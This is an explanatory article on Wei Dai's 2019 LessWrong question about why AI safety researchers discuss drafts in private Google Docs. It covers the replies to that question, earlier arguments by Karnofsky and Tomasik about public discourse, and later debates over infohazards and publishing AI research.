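# Wei Dai's "Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?"

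## What Wei Dai asked, and the debate before 2019

On 12 January 2019, Wei Dai posted the question "Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?" on LessWrong, a public forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Dai had noticed that people who work on AI safety commented far more on one another's unpublished drafts, which only invited readers could see, than on public forum posts. Dai asked why, and whether anything could make that discussion public.

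Dai wrote the post, though people sometimes credit it to Richard Ngo. LessWrong's archive lists posts by both for that day, but Ngo's is a different piece, "Comments on CAIS". Dai is a computer engineer, better known outside this field for the Crypto++ cryptographic library and for b-money, a 1998 proposal for electronic cash that the bitcoin white paper cites.

A private Google Doc here means a draft in Google's online word processor that only people the author chooses can read and comment on. Readers mostly leave inline comments, which appear beside the passage they refer to. On LessWrong, comments appear below the post, and users vote on both posts and comments, adding or removing points called karma.

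The second public site in Dai's comparison was the Alignment Forum. LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka (2018), introduced it in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* as a hub for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The LessWrong team built it, and it shares almost all its features with LessWrong, according to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*. It opened on 29 October 2018, less than three months before Dai wrote.

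### The observation and the five questions

Authors had invited Dai to comment on draft articles about AI safety. These drafts tended to attract long discussions quickly, including comments from people who almost never wrote on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. They often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post. Dai granted that some comments only pointed out typos and the like, but thought a lot of substance remained.

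This struck Dai as "kind of wasteful". Many of the comments left no trace in the finished article, because the author disagreed with them or had no room for them, and so the public never saw the ideas and arguments they contained. Dai then asked five things:

1. What is it about these Google Docs that makes people so willing to take part?
2. Would the same authors get as much discussion if they put their drafts before the public?
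3. Can public posts in general, and not only drafts, attract this kind of discussion and these participants?
4. Is there some other way to save the ideas and arguments from going to waste?
5. LessWrong already let authors share drafts, and Dai thought (without being sure) that comments on them could start out private and become public later. Did anyone use this, and if not, why not?

Dai ended by stating a preference for commenting in public, so that the effort wouldn't be wasted, and admitted having trouble understanding people who preferred commenting in private.

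Dai gave no counts and did not say how many drafts he had in mind, so the factor of ten is an impression. Public comment counts are easier to check. For 9 to 13 January 2019, LessWrong's archive lists four essays by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, with 1, 16, 19 and 23 comments. If the three with the most comments were typical, a draft with ten times as many would have well over a hundred. The format alone could explain some of that gap, since a reader who objects to six sentences in a Google Doc will probably leave six inline comments, while a forum reader might put all six objections in one comment.

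Dai's sample also included only drafts that Dai had been invited to comment on, so it came from one or more draft-sharing networks, groups of people who regularly invite one another to comment on unpublished work. Dai could not have seen how much private discussion happened elsewhere, or how many drafts in Google Docs received no comments.

Dai wrote that a great deal of discussion was now private, but did not say that it had moved from public to private over time or propose a cause. The people who replied supplied the explanations and most of the argument over how much the lost comments mattered. Others had argued both sides before Dai's post.

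### The case for talking in public, and Karnofsky's change of mind

Dai assumed that a comment does more good where anyone can read it. Brian Tomasik, who writes about ethics and reducing suffering, had already argued for this in *Why I Prefer Public Conversations*. He first published the essay on 27 July 2012 and last revised it substantively on 3 February 2017. His central claim is that a public conversation is a public good, because people who took no part in it benefit without extra effort from those who did.

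Tomasik gave six reasons for holding discussions in public, in rough order of importance. Strangers with similar interests can find the conversation through a search engine; when Felicifia, a forum on utilitarian ethics, asked its members how they had found it, more than half of those who answered had come across it through Google. A writer can link to an old thread instead of explaining the same thing again, and doesn't need the participants' permission to do so. Public text is easier to search than private mail. People the author has never met may give feedback, which may be the most useful kind because the author is least likely to have heard their ideas before. The text survives for posterity. Last, and "mostly for fun", a future artificial general intelligence that wanted to learn about ethics would read it. Tomasik limited the advice to non-sensitive discussions, and noted that whatever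 people read displaces something else they could have read, a drawback that advocates of openness tend to leave out.

Most of these benefits go to later readers or save the writer some trouble afterwards. Only the fourth, unexpected feedback, might correct the writer's thinking, and Holden Karnofsky (2017) reported nearly the opposite experience in *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse*. The essay appeared on 23 February 2017 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with money and careers. Karnofsky was a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

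Karnofsky at first strongly favored openness. In a 2007 blog post, he called the secrecy of large foundations "the most unbelievably mind-blowing arrogance of all time". He later attributed this view to two assumptions. One was that insight is spread so widely that nobody can predict who will have something useful to contribute, so the best way to find out is to publish to everyone. The other was that foundations risk little by publishing because they do not answer to the public.

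Nearly a decade of putting the organisation's reasoning online weakened both. Karnofsky was "hard-pressed to think of cases" in which a public comment from an unexpected source had raised an important new consideration and changed the organisation's views. The organisation received plenty of valuable criticism, but it came from a fairly small number of people who followed the work closely, knew the background and usually already had some relationship with the staff. The rest of the feedback was mostly familiar, apparently unreasonable or hard to understand. As for the risks, Karnofsky had come to think that many people look for lines to quote in bad faith, that many more never revise the first impression such quotations leave, and that careless public writing could sour relations with the people who gave the best criticism.

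In an earlier post, *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (16 September 2016), Karnofsky (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy would stop writing in detail about every grant. Its reasons for grants had come to depend on long conversations with specialists, and explaining them took a lot of time. Two blog posts on the risks of advanced AI had taken Karnofsky more than 70 hours and still gave only a broad outline. Readers who saw only the outline could offer little useful criticism of the whole argument, so publishing became less useful as it took more work. This weakens the later essay as evidence about the general public, because outsiders may have contributed little partly because they had seen so little of the reasoning.

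Karnofsky admitted that the outside critics might have been right, and that the failure to learn from them might be a flaw in Open Philanthropy. Another possible explanation was that he and his colleagues had valued public discussion when they were outsiders who lacked information, and valued it less once they were insiders who could get what they wanted by asking. Karnofsky thought this unflattering explanation was part of the truth, though a smaller part than the reasons above.

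Karnofsky nevertheless gave three reasons in the essay to continue publishing. First, public writing helped people understand the organisation, and some of the people it attracted later became informed critics. Second, writing for the public forced him to clarify his own thinking and often drew better feedback from insiders. Third, he sympathised with his younger self, who had been unable to find out how important institutions thought, and he worried about where the next generation of informed critics would come from "if all substantive conversations are happening offline".

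Karnofsky's working habits were close to what Dai would describe two years later. He had at least one other person, and usually several, review everything before he posted it, and he also showed drafts to some of the people whose views they addressed. The essay opens by thanking Ben Hoffman and several co-workers for reviewing a draft.

### What Karnofsky's readers answered

Most of the replies to *Some Thoughts on Public Discourse* came within two weeks. Several readers objected that Karnofsky had mainly weighed the benefits and drawbacks for Open Philanthropy, when the larger benefits went to others. The first of them argued that as an organisation becomes more expert, it learns less from publishing, but everyone else learns more. One reader said that Open Philanthropy's reports had saved months of duplicated research. Another expected that without them people would keep repeating the same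 work. Karnofsky doesn't really answer this objection in his essay, but he hardly needed to, since he also wanted to keep publishing and disagreed with these readers about how much.

Another objection was that Karnofsky's evidence could undercount the benefits of publishing. Some readers become interested through published work, a few of those become well informed, and the best informed start corresponding with the staff. By the time they say anything useful they count as insiders, so public discussion gets no credit for their help. Karnofsky accepted that this had happened in some cases, but replied that it was a reason to share enough to interest potentially helpful people, not to explain every decision or answer every critic. That seems right, but because some insiders began as readers, his tally of who supplied the good criticism cannot settle how valuable publishing was.

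A third exchange affects how to read Dai's factor of ten. Vipul Naik, who found much of Karnofsky's recent writing frustratingly vague, compared the number of comments on eight posts by Open Philanthropy and its sister organisation GiveWell, which recommends charities. Four posts that Naik considered vague had drawn 1, 1, 6 and 8 comments, and four that he considered specific had drawn 7, 14, 17 and 27. Naik took this as a sign that readers wanted concrete material. Another reader doubted that comment counts measured a post's value at all, because in their experience controversial or flawed posts drew many comments and solid, well-argued ones drew few. Drafts, too, may collect comments because they still have many flaws.

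### LessWrong names the problem

By the end of 2017 the people who ran LessWrong had begun to treat private discussion as a threat to the site. On 28 December, Raemon, a member of its team, posted *Writing Down Conversations* (Raemon 2017), a short history that began with a talk with Habryka about the site's earlier years. By their account, prominent thinkers had once posted their ideas on the site as they had them, but many then took jobs at organisations that paid them to think full time. As the organisations grew older and acquired reputations to protect, their public writing became more guarded. Many people also moved to the same few places, where talking was easier than writing. Dai's post makes no such claim about change over time. The claim rests on the recollections of two people with a stake in the site, as Raemon acknowledged. He advised writing up any important conversation quickly,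 without waiting to do it well.

Two months later, on 25 February 2018, Raemon (2018) described the problem more fully in *Meta-tations on Moderation*. He wrote that there had been a lot of progress on rationality, AI alignment and effective altruism over roughly five years, but that much of it was on scattered private blogs, Facebook, Tumblr and privately circulated Google Docs, or in conversations that nobody wrote down. Raemon quoted Karnofsky's passage on the small circle of useful critics and said he had a similar preference. If he were not working on LessWrong, he would rather discuss a new idea in a Facebook thread than on the site, because people he respected on Facebook tried to improve the idea, while LessWrong commenters often picked at parts that did not matter.

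Raemon said that his private circles disagreed a good deal, and disagreed better, because people there first tried to find out what he was aiming at. This was his answer to the objection that he simply preferred agreeable company, and he presented it as one person's report about his own friends. A second argument, which does not depend on his experience, is that people who find private conversation easier, safer or more fun will keep having it however bad the results are for everyone else. A site therefore has to offer some of the same comforts to attract that conversation.

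Raemon proposed a "Public Archipelago", named after an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander in which quarrelling factions each settle an island and live by their own rules. Authors on LessWrong would set the rules for discussion under their own posts and could delete comments that broke them, while everyone could still read what remained. LessWrong had just announced such tools for users with high karma, and some users objected strongly, especially to a function that deleted comments without a trace. They feared that authors would silence their critics. Raemon conceded that readers might think a disputed idea had more support than it did, but said that critics shut out by an author could always write a separate post. He thought the greater danger was that authors who could not have the conversation they wanted on LessWrong would have it somewhere else, where the critics could not comment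 either.

The plan addressed the complaint about bad comments better than Karnofsky's worries. An author who can delete a hostile comment still can't control who reads the post or who quotes a careless sentence from it years later. A Google Doc limits who can read a draft as well as who can comment on it. Less than a year after Raemon's post, the drafts that reached Dai were still in Google Docs.

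## Why people preferred to comment in private

Six people posted seven answers to Dai's question. LessWrong users gave the most karma to an answer by Raemon (42 points), followed by answers by ESRogs (35) and Elo (33). Nearly every explanation concerns secrecy (remarks stay off the public record), audience (who else is reading and replying), or software. Whether public posts could attract the same discussion, as Dai hoped, depends on which of these matters most, because a public site can copy Google's software and limit who replies but can't hide comments from the public.

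All six wrote on LessWrong, so they poorly represented the people who had surprised Dai most. Those people commented at length on drafts but almost never on public forums. The six could say why they found Google Docs easier, but could only guess at the other group's reasons. The karma totals have the same weakness, since they reflect which explanations appealed to people who use the forum.

### Staying off the record

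ESRogs guessed that people would rather not go on record with an off-the-cuff thought, especially if they represent an organisation. Raemon agreed, and added that people can't chat freely in public about semi-secret information or infohazards (true information that could cause harm if it spread). Two years earlier, Karnofsky had given similar reasons for guarded public writing.

Other answers were about the lasting effects of making mistakes in public. Elo wrote that being wrong in a published piece can have long-term effects on a person, which nobody needs to worry about with a draft. Thrasymachus, who preferred and used private drafts, wanted readers to catch embarrassing mistakes and objectionable-sounding sentences before they went on the public record "for as long as there's an internet archive". Thrasymachus added that people inside and outside the community had already published harsh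 criticism of others based on a careless remark.

Thrasymachus was speaking as an author, and his reason explains why an author keeps a draft private, but not why the invited readers write so much. ESRogs's explanation applies to the readers too, because a comment in a private Google Doc is as hard for outsiders to quote as the draft itself.

A public site can only partly replace this protection. Pseudonyms, which several people who answered Dai used, keep an employer's name out of a discussion, but they also hide a specialist's identity, which is part of the reason an author gives the comment weight. Comments could also be published later. Raemon thought the main thing Google Docs lacked was a button to publish all the comments along with the finished text. But people who comment freely because they expect no public record would presumably become more careful if they knew the author could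 do this, so each commenter would at least need the right to refuse.

Raemon doubted that secrecy in this strict sense explained most private drafts. He thought many documents were kept private for a more general sense of safety, which came from knowing who else was in the conversation.

### Trust and tone

Elo's more popular answer was that in a Google Doc, both author and commenter assume a comment is meant to help. Elo wrote that comments under a LessWrong post often have the tone of "you are wrong", which is less fun and puts people off taking part. One commenter replied that, if true, this sounded like a bug in LessWrong.

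Raemon had complained the year before that LessWrong commenters picked at minor points. He now said that this forces an author either to spend a long time defending a quick remark that was never the main idea, or to stay silent and seem to be ignoring a critic. Onlookers make this worse, because an objection that the author has answered ten times elsewhere may look reasonable to someone seeing it for the first time. In a private Google Doc, the author chooses the few onlookers.

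To explain why some groups escape this, Raemon borrowed a ladder of conversation styles from Abram Demski's *Combat vs Nurture & Meta-Contrarianism* (2019), which Demski had posted two days before Dai's question. It has five levels:

- Level 0 is open verbal combat. People argue for whatever suits them at that moment, and a good argument matters mainly because it shows which side others are likely to take.
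- Level 1 is face culture. Rejecting an idea comes close to rejecting the person who offered it, so the group considers bad ideas for longer than they deserve and plays down their faults. Ideally, the person who proposed a bad idea is coaxed into pointing out its flaw.
- Level 2 is intellectual debate. Arguing against an idea is a way of taking it seriously and insults nobody. But people tend to defend their own side, and they can't offer a bare intuition even when the intuition is their real reason.
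- Level 3 is mutual curiosity. Nobody has to hold a side, several possibilities can be open at once, and a person may offer evidence for and against the same one.
- Level 4 is exchanging gears. People stop trying to settle what is true and concentrate on explaining their models of how something works, trusting one another to check those models against the world later.

According to Demski, trust moves a conversation up the ladder. Debate requires enough trust that an argument doesn't feel like a personal attack, and mutual curiosity requires confidence that everyone can get past a bias toward their own ideas. Demski was surer of the middle three levels than of all five. When a commenter called everything below level 3 a waste of time, Demski replied that good intellectual progress was possible at level 2, as in analytic philosophy. Ruby's earlier post, which had prompted Demski's, contrasted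 blunt and gentle cultures, and Ruby thought the ladder measured something different.

Raemon said that LessWrong mixes people who want different levels, while the author of a Google Doc can invite only those who want the same one. Habryka made the stronger claim that the two participants who trust each other least usually set the level for the whole conversation, or something close to it. Group size then matters, because five participants form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225. As an illustration, if each pair independently had a 99 per cent chance of trusting each other enough for mutual curiosity, all the pairs in a group of five would have enough trust about 90 per cent of the time, and all those in a group of fifty less than once in 200,000. Real trust isn't independent, since friends of friends tend to get on, but Habryka's claim explains how a forum full of reasonable people could still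 sound adversarial.

Habryka thought LessWrong had made some progress on tone over the previous year. He saw karma as a partial remedy because it gives trusted members more weight without shutting out newcomers, but he wasn't sure technical measures could solve the whole problem.

A public site can restrict who comments, and the Alignment Forum was built partly to do so. In a reply to *The alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, a member of the forum's team recalled asking researchers what they wanted before it opened. Almost all said they would not take part in an open online forum because the quality of such forums was so low. For those researchers, the team member said, the closed membership was nearly the whole benefit. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but non-members comment on LessWrong, and members promote the comments they consider good enough.

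This is the best evidence that audience mattered to people outside LessWrong's regular writers, though it is one organiser's recollection. It also counts against audience as the whole explanation. The Alignment Forum already screened its commenters when Dai compared it with private drafts, yet the drafts still seemed to get far more comments. The forum was also new and lacked inline comments and personal invitations, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the gap.

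### The work a public comment takes

Lukas Gloor felt that "unpolished" comments were more acceptable in Google Docs because people expected less of them. Writing a polished comment took Gloor three to five times as long, which often removed the motivation to comment at all. If everyone were like Gloor and had a fixed amount of time, the extra effort alone would produce a three- to fivefold difference in the number of comments, which is a large part of Dai's factor of ten. The comments that people give up on would widen the gap further.

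Writers do much of the polishing for readers who don't know them. In a Google Doc shared with friends, Gloor could write that AIs "might" carry out some complicated sequence of actions without anyone concluding that he was strangely confident about the future. In public, he felt a strong urge to add qualifications, even though they were tedious. Limiting who may reply would not help much with this, because people who only read can also misunderstand.

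A few months later, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described a case that helps separate the causes. He described it in the replies to *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, a 2019 post about why alignment researchers stayed away from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Shah and a user called TurnTrout had been exchanging long comments on the Alignment Forum when they switched to private messages. Shah estimated that they reached the same level of shared understanding about five times faster than they would have through comments.

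Another commenter asked which of four differences was responsible. Shah mostly credited the conversation being in real time. He gave some credit to its privacy and the small chat format, but none to the absence of other people talking. He thought privacy and format had helped mainly because people expect a forum comment to have some depth and justification. In the chat, he could assert things without defending them and explain only the points on which the two disagreed. The missing justification also made the conversation nearly useless to newcomers, and Shah doubted that even he would understand it two months later.

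That example is a single chat between two people rather than a discussion in a Google Doc, and its speed was estimated from memory. Still, a public site could reproduce Shah's main cause by letting two people talk live and publishing the result. His lesser causes are harder to reproduce because, as in Gloor's case, the extra work comes from writing for people who may need the reasoning spelled out.

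### Being asked

One commenter added to ESRogs's list that people feel specifically asked to take part because only those invited can open the document. Thrasymachus wrote that sending someone a draft implies a promise to take their criticism seriously, whereas the author of a public post has no duty to answer every critical comment. This promise makes people more willing to spend time on the draft and can strengthen a working relationship. Sharing a draft privately also lets the author pick the critics most likely to help, and Thrasymachus expected the average quality of feedback to fall if a draft went out to everyone.

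Dai replied that invitations can also make people nervous about commenting badly. But invitations don't require secrecy or special software. An author could post a draft on a public forum, write to the same ten people who would have received the Google Doc, and promise to answer their comments. This would come close to testing Dai's second question, whether the same authors would get as much discussion in public. Nobody who replied said they had tried it.

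Elo had tried marking up other people's posts and had asked for a separate forum area for drafts, and felt that both ideas were badly received. Raemon thought the mark-up had come "out of the blue" to authors who hadn't asked for it. In a Google Doc the author already expects to revise, so suggestions are welcome, but the same detailed comments can seem intrusive to someone who didn't request them.

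### The document and the votes

ESRogs's second reason was inline comments, and Raemon made the fullest case for them. Readers immediately see the context of each comment, and Raemon suspected that giving it a physical place on the page also helps people remember what is going on, much as a memory palace helps someone recall a list by imagining its items in different rooms.

Suggested edits in Google Docs let people discuss a draft and revise it at the same time. A reader can propose new wording, others can comment on the proposal, and the author can accept it. On a blog, the author has to collect the comments, find the time and energy to write a new version, and then wait to see whether it answers the objections. Publishing also feels final, which makes posting a second draft a little odd. Raemon said that authors could bring in different groups of readers in turn, each to criticise a different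 aspect of the draft.

He described the same method for plans, which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch strongly recommended. The writer first shows the plan to one or two people as a sanity check, then to others with different perspectives. Ideally, by the time the plan is sound, the people needed to carry it out have helped shape it and agreed to their parts. Much private discussion of this kind was therefore never going to become an article.

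A commenter gave the simpler reason that more people already knew how to use Google Docs. In *Suggestion*, a later post asking LessWrong for inline comments on published posts, a user also said that people used private drafts partly because the alternative, quoting passages in a comment below the post, was poor. After trying the comments in the draft editor that LessWrong eventually built, the same user called them "pretty good".

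Two objections suggest that Google Docs itself is less important than it looks. Thrasymachus pointed out that people circulated drafts privately before Google Docs existed, so the software cannot have started the practice. In LessWrong's *Open and Welcome Thread October 2020*, a commenter complained that Google Docs encourages people to comment only on particular lines, which favours nitpicks over comments on the whole document. If so, inline comments may increase the number of comments more than they improve the discussion.

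A user called Dr. Jamchie guessed that people speak more freely in Google Docs because they have no karma to lose. Another commenter had lost karma for missing the point of an unclear piece, and expected this to happen much more often with drafts, which tend to be unclear. Karma is the easiest difference between Google Docs and a public site to remove, because the site could turn off voting for drafts. But that would also remove the votes that Habryka hoped would let trusted members set the tone, and nobody offered evidence that votes explained much of the preference for commenting in private.

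### Researchers who stayed away

*Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* gives a partial check on these answers, because several people who rarely posted replied to it. It began with a research retreat, where the vast majority of the alignment researchers were people who took little or no part in either forum. The post's writer had no chance to ask them why, so the post lists guesses, including downvotes, slow replies, harsh criticism and the effort of writing.

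One commenter who rarely took part agreed with several of the January explanations. Comments seemed to require very clear, reader-friendly writing, posts took even more effort, and debate on interesting topics was much worse than in person. Like Dr. Jamchie, this person disliked karma, but for a different reason. Votes pulled their sense of what was worth researching toward the average taste on LessWrong. Another commenter, who like the first did not mention inline comments, preferred talking in person with friends and "high-status strangers" to writing for strangers who could enter or leave a conversation whenever they liked.

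None of the January answers gave Shah's main reason. He said that most people on the two forums held assumptions about AI safety that he did not share, including a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which are mathematical descriptions of what an agent wants. Leaving out newsletters and one retrospective, he classed all of the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum as coming from that viewpoint. He talked off the forums with people who shared or understood his view, many of them at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. He thought criticism based on the other assumptions was fairly likely to be useless to him, but he would still feel obliged to answer it.

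This explanation concerns the audience, but trust and politeness don't remove the problem. People who share a forum's assumptions are unlikely to notice that those assumptions give others a reason to stay away, which may be why none of Dai's six respondents suggested this explanation.

### Thrasymachus's case for a private stage

Raemon agreed with Dai that leaving comments hidden in drafts wasted a lot of potential. Thrasymachus thought private discussion was mostly good for everyone, because early drafts and finished work need different readers.

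An early draft benefits from a small, chosen group of commenters and low stakes. If authors and critics discuss the draft in public, both risk "shouting into the void". The author has to sort through irrelevant or annoying criticism, and a critic may write careful remarks that the author ignores. By the time the work is published, it should contain fewer mistakes, which makes it more useful to people who want to learn from it rather than review it. Readers can also take publication as a sign that the author is willing to stake a reputation on the work.

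Public criticism is still useful in this scheme, because the chosen readers may form an echo chamber and miss a serious objection. It then helps to have the disagreement in the open, between the strongest versions of both positions. Thrasymachus therefore generally favoured *more* adversarial norms for public discussion, or at least more tolerance of them. What Elo saw as a fault in LessWrong's comments would be appropriate at this stage.

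Thrasymachus replied to Dai's concern about wasted comments that a commenter could adapt a private comment and post it publicly, though this took more work than writing it in public from the start. People could stop giving feedback to an author who repeatedly neglected it. Thrasymachus thought the larger danger was that some people who would benefit from a good draft-sharing network might never get into one.

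The case is persuasive about how to improve a draft, but it assumes that the draft is eventually published. Elo admitted to having unpublished drafts in Google Docs, and much of the planning Raemon described was never meant for publication. Even when an article is published, the critics best able to challenge it may already have raised their objections in the draft and have little reason to repeat them. Readers then get the author's polished position without the strongest arguments against it, which was Dai's original concern.

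## What private discussion loses, and whom it leaves out

Thrasymachus thought private drafts need not deprive readers of good objections or shut out capable outsiders, because commenters could repost their objections in public and outsiders could earn invitations by commenting well on public posts. One reply in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* agreed that people could do both but objected that they generally don't.

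### Comments that nobody reposts

The commenter gave no figures, but nobody in the thread disputed the claim. The commenter also said that reminding people to repost now and then would not change their incentives.

Commenters have little incentive to repost their objections publicly. The author has already read the objection, which was the main reason for making it. A public version has to make sense to strangers, which takes the extra polishing that often put Gloor off commenting. If the author has rewritten the passage, the objection may no longer apply. If the author hasn't published, quoting the passage would expose a draft that the commenter received in confidence. Thrasymachus had said that critics who are ignored could stop giving feedback, but that only punishes the author, and readers still don't see the argument.

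Money may not do much to get private research published. Someone who had run an organisation in the field recalled trying "many many times" to make finished research on AI strategy public. Paying the researchers more did not make them write it up faster. Paying other people to interview them and write up the notes mostly failed too, because the few who could do it well were busy with other valuable work.

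Summarizing a discussion takes less work than reposting its comments, but a reader who can't see the original can hardly tell what the summary leaves out. The loss may also grow with time. According to *Retrospective on the 2022 Conjecture AI Discussions*, each generation of arguments in a public debate can refine the last. The AI company Conjecture had invited people from the leading labs and several other groups to hold discussions that it could publish. Even so, one conversation with a DeepMind employee was still awaiting approval when the retrospective came out.

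### Getting in and staying in

In Thrasymachus's example of how an outsider can join private discussions, Alice sees Bob make good remarks in public, so she is more likely to show him her next draft or to agree to read his if he asks. This works only if people like Alice read what outsiders write, and according to the reply quoted above, they mostly don't.

Another commenter, apparently Dai, pointed out that people invited for their good comments can lose their invitations by making bad ones. This made commenting in Google Docs more stressful and less fun than commenting in public. One "dumb comment" might end the invitations, and Dai would then miss good arguments and even entire articles, since authors publish many drafts much later or never. The fear had some basis, because Dai had got into a couple of important drafts, still unpublished at the time, only by learning of them by accident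 and asking for access. Dai also felt a need to impress the other commenters, many of whom were strangers because they never took part in public forums.

Raemon, who seems to have written the next reply, called this a significant update. People had seldom invited him to documents where this could happen, and he had treated such anxiety as an edge case. He now thought the feeling of safety either mattered less than he had supposed or mattered mainly to authors rather than commenters. He still believed conversation improves when people feel they are on roughly the same page. He knew only one other person who shared Dai's experience, and said he might change his mind back. Shah then reported feeling this anxiety too, though not strongly or often.

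Raemon added that he would probably feel the same in a document shared with people of higher standing, or with people he didn't know well. Documents shared with people he knew were a "dramatically different experience". On this account, people at the edge of a draft-sharing network feel more anxious and less comfortable than those at its centre. Dai was already well known by 2019 and still found some drafts by luck, so a newcomer might not have known whom to ask.

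Evan R. Murphy later suggested two settings for Google Docs, one that would show comments only to the authors and one that would hide a commenter's name from the other commenters. Either would help with embarrassment in front of strangers, but authors could still form a low opinion of a commenter and stop inviting them. The authors-only setting would also end the discussion among commenters that had impressed Dai.

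Some later evidence suggests that insiders avoid the work of looking for outsiders. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that it was "so much easier" to deal with someone he already knew, because he had to vet a stranger from the internet. He was talking about hiring, but choosing readers for a draft involves the same shortcut. Transformer also describes a 2023 LessWrong post by David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, on why safety researchers outside universities did not publish in the usual academic venues. One reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Researchers who think this have little reason to search public comments for new critics, and Karnofsky had worried in 2017 about where such critics would come from.

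Exclusion can also make people suspicious. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic mentioned rumours of secret Google Docs and WhatsApp groups in which the movement's leaders discussed how to hide their more controversial views. Someone replied that every organisation has private documents, and that banning them would make everyone "dumber and less competent". That is probably true, but outsiders cannot tell an ordinary planning document from one about hiding controversial views.

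### What Dai found in the closed documents

Later in 2019, Dai asked on LessWrong who was thinking about global coordination for AI safety, and where they were discussing it. Many safety researchers were no longer aiming for a complete solution, but for partial ones that would buy time for coordination, or that would help only if countries and companies coordinated better than they did then. Someone told Dai that a "fair bit" of discussion about AI strategy and governance was happening in private. It often took a long time to turn into a book or paper, and people held some of it back because of infohazards.

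Dai then got access to a sample of these Google Docs, and called it small but probably at least somewhat representative. All of them seemed to rest on the assumption that a reasonable investment in technical safety could produce artificial general intelligence that was both safe and able to compete with systems built less carefully. On that assumption, the main problem for governance was to prevent a "race to the bottom", in which some developers gain a lead by spending too little on safety. But technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough. If so, an agreement to spend properly on safety would not solve the problem, and the world would eventually have to stop, limit or slow the development or use of advanced AI.

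One commenter had the same impression of governance researchers not closely involved in technical work, except the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another suggestion was to convince researchers at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and a few other organisations that safe, competitive AI was impossible, and ask them to tell governance researchers.

Dai doubted it would be so simple. One person Dai knew had left a safety organisation partly because they had come to think the task, or at least that organisation's approach to it, was too difficult. Another had said privately that they had little idea how their research would ever contribute to a safe and competitive AI, but as far as Dai knew, they had written nothing like this in public. If only a few such people spoke to governance researchers, the researchers would probably dismiss them as outliers. Dai therefore proposed a private forum where researchers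 could discuss these doubts frankly and where doing so was normal.

A commenter replied that their own impressions were very different, but that the two of them could not resolve this without discussing specific people, so they dropped it. Another commenter, whose views lay between Dai's and those of most governance researchers, thought the disagreement was mainly about whether the AI likely to arrive within 25 years could be aligned, whether extreme cooperation was plausible, and how much researchers needed to protect their credibility. This commenter gave such cooperation about a 5 per cent chance and wanted more people to work on it, but was happy for a good share of governance researchers to continue with milder proposals.

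Privacy can't be the whole cause of the gap, because some of the technical doubts were already public and governance researchers could have read them. Public work on coordination was not thriving either. One contributor to an earlier prize for papers on the subject said that people published single pieces that went "into a void", with nobody building on anyone else's. But the closed documents did prevent most technical researchers from noticing and challenging the assumption, and readers from checking Dai's summary.

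Dai proposed another private space as a remedy. It would have brought more people into the conversation, but the public still would not have seen the arguments.

### The infohazard defence

The most serious reason for leaving the public out is that some arguments may be infohazards. Bostrom (2011) warned in *Information Hazards* that people easily overlook such hazards because they are often subtler than physical threats. A related worry is the unilateralist's curse. If ten people know something and any one of them can publish it, the person most optimistic about the consequences decides for everyone, even if the other nine think publishing would do harm.

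The question came up in 2019 under a post by Convergence, a group that studies how to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Convergence wanted more research on strategy and encouraged researchers to publish their insights unless these posed information hazards. Dai noticed from the acknowledgements that the writers did not seem "plugged in" to the private discussions at places like OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. Dai was in the same position and saw three options:

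1. Try to join the private discussions.
2. Try to make them more public, for example by pushing for a public forum and inviting strategy researchers to it.
3. Create a parallel discussion in public.

Leaving aside money and infohazards, Dai guessed that parallel discussion was best, because each way of organising research has its own biases and having several helps people avoid blind spots. Dai's examples were bitcoin and updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice that Dai first proposed, both of which came out of informal online forums.

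One of the post's writers agreed, and thought a few researchers with an engaged audience could sustain the discussion. Another commenter thought ten active people would be enough. The writer thought hazardous material could stay in the draft-sharing network while everything else went public. In the writer's view, public discussion would get more varied feedback, outsiders could learn enough from it to contribute later, and people without connections would have a way in. The writer admitted to a limited understanding of infohazards and said learning more might drastically change this view.

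An opponent replied that public strategy work probably does more harm than good, because good work runs into infohazards and bad work creates confusion. The opponent concluded that prudent funders would not want to pay for it. The writer called this a very strong claim and offered two published works as counterexamples: Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which describes advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single agent, and the paper on the unilateralist's curse. The opponent answered that private processes can produce good public results, and asked whether any public discussion would have led to Drexler's work.

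That is a fair answer to the examples, but it narrows the original claim considerably. If Drexler's conclusions are safe to publish, many of the objections people raised to his drafts presumably are too. An infohazard is also a reason to show a draft to few people, but it is a reason to choose friends only when friendship is the only available evidence that someone can keep a secret.

A different critic was most concerned about attention hazards, the harm done by drawing notice to an idea, and so declined to discuss details in public. This left other readers unable to judge the argument. One of them asked what successful private strategy research would look like from outside, and concluded from the lack of visible results that either nobody was doing it or it wasn't working. But successful secret work might also leave few traces. In the thread on global coordination, someone who took infohazards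 seriously argued that hazardous ideas tend to become public within years anyway, so there may be an advantage in presenting them carefully first.

### Keeping ideas among trusted researchers

Five years later, Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, applied the infohazard argument to nearly the whole field. Leake was co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, which works on the theory of agents. She wrote on 2 May 2024 that ideas about AI should be shared only privately, among trusted alignment researchers.

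Leake reasoned that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building just any superintelligence, and that far more people, with far more resources, are trying to do the latter, so a published idea is likely to help them more. She said researchers should ask whether an idea helps alignment *more than* it helps capabilities, and she thought it almost never does. She also said there was no infrastructure for sharing research privately, and suggested that people keep their ideas to themselves. Researchers who did so would lose even the private comments that Dai wanted to save.

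Many commenters disagreed. One, leogao, argued that ideas that greatly help capabilities are hard to find, and that researchers ignore most ideas until someone shows that they work. Leogao thought fear of speaking was already harming alignment research, and that the harm would grow if people became afraid even to think about capabilities.

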